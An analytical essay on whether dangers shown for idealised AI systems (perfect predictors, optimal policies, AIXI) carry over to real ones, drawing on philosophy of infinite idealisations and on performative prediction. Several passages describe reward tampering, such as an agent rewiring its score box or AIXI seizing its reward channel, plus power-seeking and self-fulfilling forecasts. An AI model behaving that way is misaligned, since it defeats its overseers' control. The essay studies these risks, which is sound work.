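# Arguments from Idealised Capability: Burden of Proof and the Step from Ideal to Real Systems

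## The argument from an idealised capability

An argument from idealised capability infers that real systems are dangerous because an ideal one would be. One example starts from a perfect predictor, a hypothetical computer system whose forecasts are as accurate as the facts allow. If someone asked whether a bank would fail next month, it would give the best probability that the state of the world supports. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that such a system would be dangerous, for instance because a malicious user could use it to find out which of a hundred planned attacks would succeed. The argument concludes that the prediction systems people are building now are dangerous too.

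Prediction is central to current AI. The language models behind chatbots are first trained to predict how human-written texts continue. Some researchers want to use predictors to make other AI systems safer. *AI Safety* (2026) describes one such design, Scientist AI, which is built around a "Predictor" that estimates how likely events are and what possible actions would lead to, without pursuing outcomes of its own. If another program proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor forecasts the consequences, and the patch goes ahead only if the forecasts meet safety thresholds fixed in advance. A proof that perfect prediction is dangerous would count against all of these systems only if several further claims, which are easy to leave unstated, are also true.

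### Levels and ideals

A capability level is a degree of ability at a kind of task, specified precisely enough to tell whether a system has it. For example, forecasting tomorrow's maximum temperature in Paris to within one degree, nine days out of ten, is a capability level. "Superintelligent" describes one only if someone specifies the tasks and the degree of ability at them. An idealised capability is an ability with the practical limits removed, for instance by assuming perfect accuracy or unlimited computation. People who reason about such systems generally don't expect anyone to build one.

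Even a perfect predictor, the ideal for forecasting, does not know everything. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that uncertainty at the scale of atoms can make large-scale motion unpredictable in a surprisingly short time, and that no amount of intelligence removes this uncertainty. A perfect predictor's best answer to some questions will therefore be "50%". A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that this puts no useful limit on what a capable system can do. People handle weather they cannot forecast by preparing for whatever comes, and an expert pinball player keeps the machine in states they can still control. If the commenter is right, a system could be dangerous even if its forecasts were far from perfect.

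For action, the corresponding ideal is the optimal policy. A policy is a rule that selects an action in every situation, and a reward is a number that scores how things are going. If r₁, r₂, …, r_T are the rewards that an agent receives over T steps, the optimal policy π* is the policy with the highest expected total in a given environment:

π* = argmax_π E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | π, environment]

An optimal policy, by this definition, can be harmless, and many children know the one for noughts and crosses. Whether it is dangerous depends on the environment and the reward. *MIRI's Approach*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives a simple example. A box presents questions and prints a score for the answers. A program with enormous computing power considers every hypothesis about how the box works, up to some limit of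 complexity. It discards the hypotheses that its observations contradict, gives more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and takes whatever actions they predict will lead to high scores. If the box can't be broken, the program becomes very good at answering questions. If it can, the highest-scoring plan is very likely to be opening the box and altering it so that it always prints the top score.

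### The four premises

To get from a case like this to a conclusion about real systems, the argument needs four premises:

1. The ideal system would be dangerous.
2. The danger also appears at some finite capability level (the *transfer premise*).
3. Real systems will attain that level (the *reach premise*).
4. Defences will not have kept pace when they do.

Each premise needs its own evidence. A thought experiment or a theorem can support the claim that the ideal is dangerous. The transfer premise needs evidence about imperfect systems, such as a theorem that still holds when the system makes errors, or an experiment in which the danger appears at modest ability. The claim about the ideal does not establish the transfer premise, because an infinite object can have properties that none of its finite approximations share. The reach premise is about technology and investment, so the relevant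 evidence is trends in ability and reasons to think they will or will not continue. The claim about defences needs evidence about what everyone else does, such as how fast hospitals patch their software or whether regulators restrict access to the system.

Critics often dispute only one premise. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which a machine modifies itself until it is superintelligent and destroys humanity in pursuit of a poorly specified goal. The paper argues that the scenario depends on the machine modifying itself to rapidly improve its ability to predict its environment, and uses a Bayesian model of a reasoning agent to argue that such improvement has important limits. This is an objection to the reach premise, and it does not depend on how dangerous a perfect predictor would be. It also applies only to self-modification. A system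 might reach the dangerous level without rewriting itself if people keep supplying it with more data and bigger computers.

### Sempere on reasoning "in the limit"

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who accepts much of the case for concern, gives the clearest statement of what goes wrong when someone skips the middle premises. His *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) sets out roughly this chain of reasoning. An arbitrarily capable process would be a great danger to humanity, so the danger begins at some point, "either at arbitrary intelligence or before it". If AI keeps improving, it will eventually match a single human mind and then greatly exceed it, which would be dangerous.

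Sempere agrees with this chain as a claim about the limit. He is much more doubtful about using it to justify specific dangers in the near future. A forecast of when AI will surpass human ability, even an accurate one, does not show that the dangers of an arbitrarily capable system will arrive on the same date. (He also suspects that dangers may appear early in a milder form.)

The phrase "either at arbitrary intelligence or before it" in his first step leaves open that the danger begins only at the ideal itself, in which case no real system would ever show it. The transfer premise rules this out, but the chain contains no argument for doing so. The next step also has a gap, because the chain gives no reason to think that the level at which a system "greatly exceeds a human mind" is the level at which it "is a great danger to humanity".

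For one kind of task, let c(t) be the ability of the best real systems at date t, and let c* be the danger threshold, meaning the lowest capability level at which a given danger appears under stated conditions of access and defence. The claim about the ideal and the transfer premise together establish that c* is finite, but they put no upper bound on it. A forecast of harm also needs a date t at which c(t) ≥ c*. If ability levels off below the threshold, that date never comes, even though it remains true that some level is dangerous. If ability grows without bound, the date does come, but it could be five years away or five hundred. Better defences also raise the threshold, so a forecaster has to compare two changing quantities, c(t) and c*(t), and knowing that c*(t) is finite today is little help in predicting which will be larger in ten years.

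Sempere also raises a doubt relevant to the claim about defences. He thinks AI could meet some agreed definition of general intelligence and people could adapt, as they did to electricity and the internet. In his view, accepting that AI could matter as much as the industrial revolution does not commit someone to the claim that it would be maximally transformative.

He also worries that multi-step arguments lose probability at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the four premises probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The product is about 30%, so a person can find every premise more likely than not and still think the conclusion probably false. Sempere reports a reply from Nate Soares, who argues that splitting a risk into many steps biases the estimate downwards. Sempere answers that a low product might result from a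 biased method or from a danger that really does require several things to go wrong, and that one should give some weight to each possibility. This seems right, but a low product limits only the support that this particular argument provides, because real systems could be dangerous for reasons unrelated to any ideal.

His own estimates show how far apart the limit and the forecast can be. He gave a probability of about 40% that building advanced power-seeking AI would become possible and financially feasible by 2070, and about 10% for "doom", while a person he met at a social event put doom by 2070 at 96%. The 40% is a judgment about the reach premise and should now be revised in light of progress since 2023, but the logical point does not depend on the number.

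Some who admit that the threshold is unknown see this as a reason for concern. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that when a system optimises very hard for a measurable target that differs slightly from what its developers wanted, the two diverge dangerously beyond some breaking point. It holds that nobody can locate this point in advance and that loss of control would be irreversible, and concludes that there should be a principled limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI. This may be a good argument for caution, though its strength depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. It does not provide a forecast, because if the breaking point cannot be located, nobody can say that the next generation of systems will cross it.

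### Three uses of an ideal

Sempere's objection applies to forecasts. Researchers also use ideal systems for two less ambitious purposes, and it is a mistake to judge that work as a forecast.

One use of an idealised case is to find possible failures. Sempere thinks that many of the early arguments about AI risk came from picturing something like AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an agent with unlimited computing power, or a much stronger version of Eurisko, an early program that devised its own rules of thumb. He calls this a fruitful way to generate things that could go wrong, but not a demonstration that they will. He lists several worries that may not carry over by default to near-term systems, including alien values, a drive for world domination and skilled long-term deception. For this purpose, the ideal case only has to suggest something worth checking. Sometimes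 even a very weak system shows the suggested failure. MIRI recounts a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a simple genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to design an oscillating circuit. One of its solutions didn't use the board's capacitors, and instead used the circuit tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A weak search process had reached its target by a route that nobody anticipated, as the ideal case would suggest. The experiment supports the claim that this kind of failure carries over to real systems, but because the circuit was harmless, it doesn't show at what level of capability the failure becomes dangerous.

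Another purpose is to show that a problem would persist even with unlimited resources. *Unbounded Analysis*, a page on the online reference work Arbital, describes the method and illustrates it with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because one move does not follow necessarily from another as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation. The search tree is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. No real computer could run the search, but it showed what kind of work playing chess is, which Poe had not understood. A computer, Deep Blue, beat the world champion 47 years later. Forecasters could not have predicted that delay from Shannon's ideal player, and Deep Blue won without playing perfectly.

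Any solution that works on a real computer would also work on an unlimited one. So if people cannot say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, they cannot yet solve it with less. Unlike the argument about danger, this inference from the ideal to the real is deductive and needs no transfer premise. MIRI uses it to choose research problems, by asking what its researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. Its example is a Jupiter-sized computer with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. The known brute-force methods treat each hypothesis about the world as a sealed unit that outputs observations and a score. They cannot look inside a hypothesis and count the carbon atoms, so they cannot pursue a goal about diamond rather than a score.

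*Safety Engineering, Target Selection, and Alignment Theory* tries to correct a common misreading of this kind of work as prediction, using an analogy to rocketry. Without calculus, nobody can plot a rocket's course. A sceptic who asks what bad thing will then happen to the rocket, and whether the pilot will be unable to add up tiny vectors fast enough, has misunderstood the worry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, extended the analogy into a fictional dialogue set in a world that has rockets but no theory of gravity. His researcher studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles an airless, perfectly spherical Earth. She knows that no one will reach the Moon by cannon, but argues that anyone able to plot a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

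*Unbounded Analysis* also describes the method's pitfalls. Nobody can run the programs, so errors are more likely to go unnoticed. A theorist can also assume away the hard part. To study whether an agent would build successors that share its goals, one could suppose that it simulates each successor exactly, but then the agent must be larger than anything it builds, which removes the interesting question. The page also distinguishes unlimited computing power from other unrealistic assumptions, such as an agent that knows its environment perfectly or that nothing outside can damage. This distinction matters for the deduction above because extra computing power only adds options, while changing the environment can change the problem, in which case a result about the ideal may not apply to real cases at all.

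In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, a LessWrong post on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), johnswentworth (2020) recommends assuming unlimited data and computation and asking which failures remain, since those are likely to be the hard ones. When a commenter objected that some failures might be quirks of one ideal algorithm, he agreed that a single algorithm's failure does not show that the problem is hard. A solution may use the unlimited resources, and if a designer can avoid the failure by choosing another algorithm, the problem is easy.

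The remaining use is to forecast harm, and only this one needs all four premises. AIXI shows how easily a writer can move from the other uses to a forecast. According to *Unbounded Analysis*, AIXI would try to seize control of its reward channel, and because Hutter had specified the agent completely, nobody could reply that they had meant a different agent. That gives researchers a good reason to look for reward tampering in real systems. It also shows that unlimited computation does not by itself make a reward-maximiser do what its designers want. To forecast that a commercial system will seize its reward channel and do serious damage, one would also have to show that the behaviour appears at some limited level of computation, that developers will build agents above that level, and that the safeguards around the channel will fail.

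The same demands apply to arguments that infer safety from an ideal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) defends the Scientist AI design on the ground that the Predictor's training aims at an honest endpoint and does not reward its predictions' effects on the world. The paper treats it as a separate question whether training, before reaching that endpoint, could produce Predictors that still make errors and are dangerous.

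## When the properties of a limit hold for finite systems

The transfer premise is a special case of inferring the properties of real systems from those of idealised ones. Philosophers of science have studied this step at length because physicists constantly reason from frictionless planes and infinite crystals to real ones. The results are sometimes accurate to many decimal places and sometimes wrong for every real system, however large.

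### Approximations and idealisations

The philosopher of science John Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, separates two ways of simplifying. An approximation is an inexact description of the system someone wants to know about, the target. An idealisation is a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the target. One of his examples is a body of unit mass falling from rest through a thin medium such as air. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and k is a small friction coefficient, its speed after time t is

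v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

The formula v = gt is nearly right for a body early in its fall through air, and using it for that body is approximating. Idealising means imagining a different body, falling in a vacuum, for which the formula is exactly true.

Anyone can turn an idealisation into an approximation by keeping the description and discarding the imaginary system, but it is not always possible to turn an approximation into an idealisation. A colony of bacteria that keeps doubling follows the law n(t) = n(0)e^(kt) more and more closely as it grows, because bacteria come in whole numbers and rounding matters less in a big colony. But an infinite colony would not fit the law perfectly, because the equation would reduce to infinity equals infinity.

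A perfect predictor is an idealisation in this sense, a system distinct from any real one. Whether we can infer anything about real systems from its dangers depends on how those systems approach the ideal.

### Three shapes

To show what can go wrong, Norton enlarges a ball of radius 1 in three ways, each time tracking the ratio of surface area to volume. He uses "limit property" for the value the ratios approach and "limit system" for the infinite shape at the end of the sequence, if there is one.

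Suppose someone cuts the ball in half and puts a cylinder of length a between the halves, making a capsule. Its area is 2πa + 4π and its volume is πa + 4π/3. As the capsule lengthens, the rounded ends matter less and the ratio of area to volume tends to 2. An infinite cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, if the ratio is calculated from longer and longer finite pieces, so anyone interested in long capsules can safely study the infinite cylinder.

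If the ball instead grows equally in all directions, the ratio is 4πr² divided by 4πr³/3, or 3/r, which tends to 0. There is no infinite sphere with this ratio, because its surface would consist of points infinitely far from the centre, and space has no such points. The limit is still informative, since it means that very large finite spheres have very small ratios.

Stretching the ball in a single direction produces an ellipsoid. If a is the distance from its centre to its tip, the volume is 4πa/3 and the area approaches π²a as a grows, so the ratio of area to volume tends to 3π/4, or about 2.36. The limit system is again the infinite cylinder, with a ratio of 2. The two ratios differ because an ellipsoid tapers however long it is. Halfway from the centre to the tip, its radius is always about 0.87. The taper disappears only in the infinite case, where there are no tips.

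| Shape | Ratio at size 1 | Size 10 | Size 100 | Limit of the ratios | Ratio of the limit system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule (cylinder length a) | 2.57 | 2.12 | 2.01 | 2 | 2 |
| Sphere (radius r) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0 | no such system |
| Ellipsoid (centre to tip a) | 3 | 2.37 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2 |

Capsules and ellipsoids approach the same infinite cylinder, but their ratios approach different numbers. Even someone who knew everything about the cylinder would therefore need to know which family a long thin object belongs to before they could work out its ratio. Similarly, two designs for a forecasting system could both approach perfect accuracy while one remained much more dangerous than the other at every finite stage.

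The problem also arises in physics. Norton's *Infinite Idealizations* (2012) discusses the "reversible" transfer of heat, a standard example in thermodynamics textbooks. A body at temperature 10 passes 100 units of heat to a body at temperature 9 in one unit of time, which creates 1.11 units of entropy, a measure of lost capacity to do work. If the temperature gap is only 0.0001, the same transfer takes 10,000 units of time but creates only 0.0001 units of entropy. As the gap shrinks further and the time grows in proportion, the limiting properties are a gap of zero, 100 units of heat transferred and no entropy created. No process has all three, because two bodies at the same temperature exchange no heat, however long they remain in contact.

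An infinite system can also behave in ways that none of its finite counterparts do. Norton considers a row of equal masses joined by springs, a simple model of a crystal. Any finite row that starts at rest stays at rest unless something disturbs it. The equations for an infinite row also allow the masses to start moving by themselves, each driven by the next one along, without end. This violates the conservation of energy. Physicists who work with infinite systems add conditions to exclude such solutions. Norton concludes that where finite and infinite systems behave differently, the results for the finite systems should take precedence. Similarly, a theorist who finds a startling behaviour in an ideal agent should ask whether it comes from the agent's ability or from the infinity in the model.

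### Danger as a function of capability

Let c measure ability at one kind of task, and let D(c) be the probability that a system with that ability causes a particular catastrophe, with access and defences held fixed. Suppose that

D(c) = c/(c + k)

for some positive constant k. Whatever k is, D(c) tends to 1 as c grows, so an ideal system would be almost certain to cause the catastrophe. The constant k is the ability at which the probability reaches one half.

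Suppose the best systems today have c = 1,000. If k is 10, the probability is already about 99%, and nobody should switch them on. If k is a trillion, the probability is about one in a billion, and even if c doubled every year, the probability would take roughly 30 years to reach 50%. Someone who has proved only that the limit is 1 cannot tell these cases apart, although they call for opposite decisions.

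Physicists face a version of this problem. They assume infinitely many particles to explain phenomena such as boiling, and infinite time to explain why systems settle into equilibrium. Palacios (2018) compares the two assumptions in *Had We But World Enough, and Time... But We Don't!* She argues that assuming infinitely many particles is justifiable because the limiting behaviour already appears at the particle numbers of real systems. When time is assumed to be infinite, however, the behaviour may appear only after a finite time that is too long to be realistic. She concludes that the justification must include the rate of convergence.

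The danger can also be 0 at every finite c but 1 in the ideal system. The values for finite systems still converge, but to 0, so the ideal is no guide to them, as with the cylinder and the ellipsoids. This would happen with an agent whose plan to seize power would succeed with probability c/(c + k), and which acts only if success is certain. No finite version acts, while the ideal version does. But if the agent will act at a probability of 99.9%, the danger appears at c = 999k. So whether the ideal system's danger carries over to finite systems can depend on a detail of the agent's decision rule that a description of the ideal might not include.

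A danger can also peak before the limit. The function D(c) = 4kc/(c + k)² tends to 0 as c grows, so the ideal is safe, but it equals 1 when c = k. This might describe a system that is skilled enough to run a chemical plant but not to prevent an explosion. Anyone who infers that real systems are safe because the ideal is honest or error-free has to rule out such a peak.

The growing sphere also has a counterpart, which supports those who worry about highly capable systems. Two players each name a whole number, and the larger number wins. One always names m, and the other picks at random from 1 to n. When n is larger than m, the second player wins with probability (n − m)/n, which tends to 1 as n grows. No ideal player can pick from all the whole numbers with equal probability, because no such distribution exists, but this does not show that the first player is safe. Likewise, showing that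 perfect capability is impossible or incoherent does not refute a claim about very high capability if that claim has independent support.

### What a sound transfer needs

These cases suggest three requirements. The danger must be a quantity that finite systems have, such as a probability of harm. Its values for finite systems must converge to its value for the ideal. And there must be a bound on how far a system of a given ability can differ from the ideal, such as a rate of convergence.

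The contribution of the bound is easy to derive. Let D* be the ideal system's probability of causing the harm, and let d be a lower probability that would already be unacceptable. Suppose someone proves that |D(c) − D*| ≤ b(c), where b(c) shrinks to zero as c grows. Then D(c) is at least D* − b(c), and the danger is at least d as soon as

b(c) ≤ D* − d.

Convergence alone guarantees that this happens at some finite c, which is enough for the transfer premise. If b(c) is known, it also gives an upper bound on the danger threshold c*. In the example above, b(c) is k/(c + k), so a probability of 90% requires c = 9k, which is 90 when k is 10 and nine trillion when k is a trillion. A theorem about optimal policies describes only the ideal unless it also covers nearly optimal policies.

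Once someone has such a bound, they no longer need the ideal system. Norton makes this point about physics, arguing that even a well-behaved limit system adds nothing beyond the limit properties that the finite systems already had.

Nguyen and Frigg (2020), in *Unlocking Limits*, are more positive about ideal models and explain precisely how to read them. On their view, a scientific model comes with a key, as a map comes with a scale. When litmus paper turns red in acid, for example, the key translates the colour into a level of acidity rather than a claim that the acid is red. A "limit key" translates an exact feature of an extreme model into a weaker claim about the target, that the target's value is within some margin ε of the model's. The key works only if the values for finite systems have a limit, the model has a value at that limit, and the model's value equals the limit of the finite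 values.

Carpeting a staircase shows how a property of the limit can fail to hold for finite systems. Suppose a staircase rises one unit over a horizontal distance of one unit. The treads and risers add up to a length of 2, however many steps there are. A buyer who models the staircase as having infinitely many steps gets a straight slope of length √2, or about 1.41, and buys nearly 30% too little carpet.

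Their successful case is a ski jumper, modelled as a block sliding down a frictionless slope. After time t the block has travelled ½gt² sin θ, where θ is the angle of the slope. If the model leaves out only friction, with coefficient μ, the real distance is shorter by ½gt²μ cos θ. On a 30-degree slope with μ = 0.05, the model gives 22.1 metres after three seconds, which overestimates the distance by 1.9 metres. The frictionless model is still informative because we can calculate its error. That error grows with the square of the time, so a margin that holds for three seconds will not hold for thirty.

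Real slopes are bumpy, and unknown forces may act on the skier. Nguyen and Frigg accept that in such cases nobody can prove that the target converges to the model. Scientists assume it does and estimate the margin from their background knowledge. The long success of this practice in mechanics supports them, although it has failed even there. Henri Poincaré discovered that three bodies attracting one another by gravity can follow widely diverging paths from almost identical starting points, so a limit key for such a system is reliable only over a limited time. If an error doubles every day, for example, making the initial error a thousand times smaller extends useful forecasts by only about ten days. Arguments about very capable AI have no comparable record of success, so assuming convergence without proof is riskier there.

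### The dispute over indispensable idealisations

Some philosophers think Norton is too quick to subordinate infinite systems to finite ones. Their main example is the phase transition, such as an iron bar's loss of magnetism when heated past a critical temperature. Physicists calculate the bar's thermal properties from its partition function, a sum with one positive exponential term for each possible arrangement of its parts. A finite sum of such terms is always analytic, which rules out kinks and jumps in those properties. But physicists define a phase transition as a failure of this smoothness, and by that definition only an infinite bar can have one. The property is absent at every finite size and present in the limit system, yet real iron bars, which are finite, do lose their magnetism.

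Batterman (2004), in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, concludes that understanding real, finite systems requires the infinite idealisation "in a very strong sense", though he admits this sounds outlandish. He distinguishes regular limits, which nearby cases approach smoothly, from singular ones, where behaviour at the limit differs in kind from behaviour near it. He argues that the limit is singular at critical points, and that the infinite model represents a qualitative difference people can observe, such as that between the magnetised and unmagnetised states. He argues similarly about water dripping from a tap, where the equations of fluid flow develop infinities as a drop breaks away. Craig Callender disagrees. He thinks physicists take the textbook definition of a phase transition too literally, and that the change in a real magnet only approximates a discontinuity.

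Norton sides with Callender and offers a toy example. The curve f(x) = (x/L)^(2n) is smooth for every whole number n. As n grows, it becomes almost flat between −L and L and almost vertical just outside, until no measurement could distinguish it from a box with square corners. The corners are a useful fiction about curves with large n, and explaining them doesn't require a curve with infinite n. He adds that if experimenters established a true discontinuity in a piece of ordinary matter, they would refute the theory that matter consists of finitely many atoms.

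Nguyen and Frigg trace part of the disagreement to the choice of property. If the property is the break in smoothness, no finite bar has it, so a limit key fails. If it is the magnetisation curve, as Jeremy Butterfield recommends, the key works, because the curves for larger and larger bars converge to the curve for the infinite model. Nguyen and Frigg leave open which choice is right. The choice of property also matters for the agent that waits for certainty. A high probability of success transfers to real agents even though certainty doesn't, and the high probability is what potential victims care about.

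Strevens, in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, takes a position between Norton and Batterman. Biologists often say that chance plays no part in the evolution of an infinite population. Taken literally this makes no sense, because a population with infinitely many animals of types A and B has no definite proportion of As. The proportion is a half if you count one A for every B, but two thirds if you count two. Strevens instead builds the idealised model from models of finite populations of 10, 25, 50 and so on, keeping only their predictions about proportions and finding the rule they converge to. In his example, type A's expected share of the next generation is 60%, and the spread around that figure shrinks as the population grows. He regards the resulting rule as a genuine model that can explain real evolution, although nothing in it represents an infinite number of animals.

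His construction needs a measure of closeness, and the right measure depends on what the model is supposed to predict. The choice of measure also matters when assessing danger. A sequence of forecasting systems could approach perfect average accuracy while every system in it remained wrong about some rare class of questions. If an attacker needed answers to those questions, average accuracy would be a poor measure of the risk.

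The wider debate is still open. Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues, in *Infinite Idealizations in Science*, list several philosophers on each side and others who have tried to find a middle way. But even if Batterman is right, an argument from idealised capability still needs the transfer premise. In his examples, he uses the infinite model to understand behaviour that people have already observed in finite systems, whereas an argument from idealised capability starts with the infinite model and has to establish that finite systems will show the behaviour at all.

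### Checking an ideal without a full proof

The three requirements may look too strict, since almost nobody can prove a rate of convergence for a complicated real system. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) argue that a related demand in their own field is too strict. De-idealisation means checking whether a result survives when the simplifying assumptions become more realistic. The motive is John Earman's principle that an effect is not genuine if it vanishes once the idealisations are removed. Critics object that scientists can't undo all their idealisations and return to a complete description of the world. Luo and Chua reply that this demand is too idealised, because nobody has a complete description. They argue that it is enough to show that a model is close, in the respects that matter, to something more realistic. They also think that recent work, including Norton's,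 has largely answered Batterman's worry.

The most rigorous check varies a parameter within one family of models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, assumes that molecules have no volume and do not interact. The van der Waals equation adds one constant for the forces between molecules and another for their volume. It becomes the ideal gas law as both constants go to zero. Comparing the two equations shows that the ideal gas law is reliable at low pressure and high temperature. The van der Waals equation is also only a model, but it is realistic enough for this purpose.

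Sometimes there is no parameter to vary. The first mathematical models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that the singularities in them, where the theory breaks down, were artefacts of that assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later derived singularities without assuming the symmetry, from much more general conditions and with a different mathematical definition of "singularity". Luo and Chua count this as de-idealisation because the same feature reappeared in a more realistic family of models. Scientists can also compare a model's predictions with measurements as they refine it. If the gap keeps narrowing across many settings, the model gains support, and people can judge from the size of the remaining gap where to use it.

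This more relaxed standard reasonably makes the transfer premise easier to establish. A researcher who finds a danger in an ideal agent could look for it in agents with limited memory, noisy observations and partly mistaken beliefs. If it appeared in all of them, it would be much less likely to be an artefact of unlimited computation. The level of ability at which the danger appears could still be almost anywhere, since the danger might require enormous ability in every bounded model. Narrowing the range would take measurements of real systems of increasing ability. Researchers can collect these for mild failures, such as a program tampering with its score in a game. For a catastrophe, they have to extrapolate from the mild cases and justify the assumption that the severe failure follows the same curve.

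## Arguments that a perfect predictor would be dangerous

There are at least three separate arguments that a perfect predictor would be dangerous. The first is about forecasts that alter the events they describe, the second is about the strange hypotheses that a predictor with unlimited computing power would have to weigh, and the third is about how much ability it takes to predict human writing. They rely on different idealised features, so anyone applying them to real systems has to check, for each argument, whether the danger remains without the idealisation.

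### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People act on forecasts, so a forecast can change the event it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions "performative". In their example, a lender estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The argument for danger has four premises. First, people see the predictor's forecasts and act on them. Second, their actions change the probability of the predicted event. Third, the predictor's designers want forecasts that match what happens after publication. Fourth, sometimes the only forecasts that would match are followed by bad outcomes. If all four hold, an accurate predictor causes harm that would not occur if it published no forecasts.

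Suppose a predictor publishes a probability p that a certain bank will fail next month. Nervous depositors withdraw money when p is high, so once the forecast is out, the bank's chance of failure is

f(p) = 0.02 + 0.9p.

If the predictor announces a 0% chance that the bank will fail, the actual chance is 2%, so the forecast is slightly too low. If it announces 2%, the chance rises to 3.8%, so the forecast is still too low. A forecast p is accurate only if p = 0.02 + 0.9p, which gives 20%. A perfect predictor that has to publish a number must therefore publish 20%, which makes the bank ten times as likely to fail as a forecast of 0 would.

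The same thing can happen without a perfect predictor. Suppose the predictor is an ordinary statistical model, and its owners retrain it every month on what happened to banks like this one after the last forecast. If the first forecast is 0, 2% of the banks fail, so the retrained model forecasts 2%. That forecast raises the failure rate to 3.8%, which becomes the next forecast, and the following two are 5.4% and 6.9%. After n rounds the forecast is 0.2(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is about 13% after 10 rounds and 18% after 22. The gap between forecast and outcome narrows each time, so an owner who checked only the model's accuracy would think it was improving.

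Perdomo and colleagues study this kind of retraining in general. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes when people act on that model, and ℓ for a loss function that measures its errors. Each round of retraining picks

θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, as it does for the bank at 20%. Retraining provably converges quickly to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and a small change in the model has a small enough effect on outcomes. If the effect is too strong, retraining may never settle. Suppose an alarming forecast brings a government rescue, so that a forecast of p makes the chance of failure 0.44 − 1.2p, or zero if that is negative. The accurate forecast is again 20%, but a model that starts at 10% moves to 32%, then 5.6%,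 then 37%, and eventually alternates between 0 and 44%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that repeated retraining can also reach stable points with neural networks, though the simple procedure has limitations.

The harm does require depositors to trust the forecast. Let s be the strength of their reaction, which is 0.9 in the example. The accurate forecast is then 0.02/(1 − s), or 4% when s is 0.5 and 100% when s is 0.98. Depositors probably trust a more skilful predictor more, so capability matters indirectly, but a fashionable model with little skill could do the same damage. These numbers are invented, and how strongly real depositors respond to published forecasts is an empirical question.

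As Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used fixed-point theorems to prove that accurate public forecasts exist, but they gave no efficient way to find them. Perdomo gives an efficient method that works even if outcomes jump abruptly as the forecast changes, as long as the predictor may randomise. Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing if the forecast is below 10%, but the government steps in and prevents the failure if the forecast is 10% or more. No single number is accurate. But a predictor that announces 9.99% a third of the time and 10% otherwise is right on average, because a tenth of such banks will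 fail.

His paper also shows that accuracy in this sense can be a poor goal. One common way to score a forecast is its expected squared error, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0, so that lower is better. For the original bank the accurate forecast of 20% scores 0.16, while an announcement of 0 scores 0.02, because the bank then almost always survives. The comparison changes with the bank's underlying risk, if depositors react as before:

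| Chance of failure after a forecast of 0 | Only accurate forecast | Its expected squared error | Forecast with the lowest error | Chance of failure after that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 0.16 | 0 | 2% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 or 100% | 5% or 95% |
| 6% | 60% | 0.24 | 100% | 96% |

In the middle row, the only accurate forecast has a higher error than any other forecast the predictor could make. Perdomo proves more generally that a predictor can pass a very broad class of accuracy tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases in which retraining converges on the point with the highest error. The bottom row is more alarming, because a predictor that chose the forecast with the best score would announce certain failure, and the bank would nearly always fail.

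People disagree about whether a real predictor would seek such outcomes. The AI researcher Abram Demski wrote a story about a forecasting machine called the Predict-O-Matic, whose users act on its answers and so help to make them true. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) replied that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, because while computing a forecast it has no information about what the forecast will be. Its model of the world may include a box on a desk that issues predictions, but nothing in ordinary training identifies that box as the machine itself. A commenter, evhub, disagreed because training favours simple models, and a model that uses the same machinery to describe its own forecasting and the box's is simpler than one with a separate description of each.

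Another commenter thought the answer depends on the training data. If developers keep training the machine on events that its forecasts influenced, training will favour versions that find self-confirming answers. If they train it only on data it could not have influenced and then stop, it probably won't behave this way. Demski thought the line between these cases was blurry. If someone often asks the machine what they are going to do and then tends to do it, training reinforces the predictions that work well as suggestions, and the person's behaviour becomes more regular. The forecasts gradually become self-fulfilling, although neither the person nor the machine is aiming for that.

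In the original bank example, the dispute makes no difference to an accurate predictor, which forecasts 20% either way. It matters when more than one forecast would be accurate. Suppose a bank has a 6% chance of failing if the forecast is below 10%, and a 95% chance if it is higher, because depositors panic. Forecasts of 6% and 95% are both accurate. A model that starts near zero and is retrained will settle at 6%. A predictor that searched for the accurate forecast with the lowest expected squared error would choose 95%, because its error is 0.048, compared with 0.056 for the 6% forecast. To do this deliberately, the predictor would need a good model of its own effect on depositors, a capability that retraining does not require.

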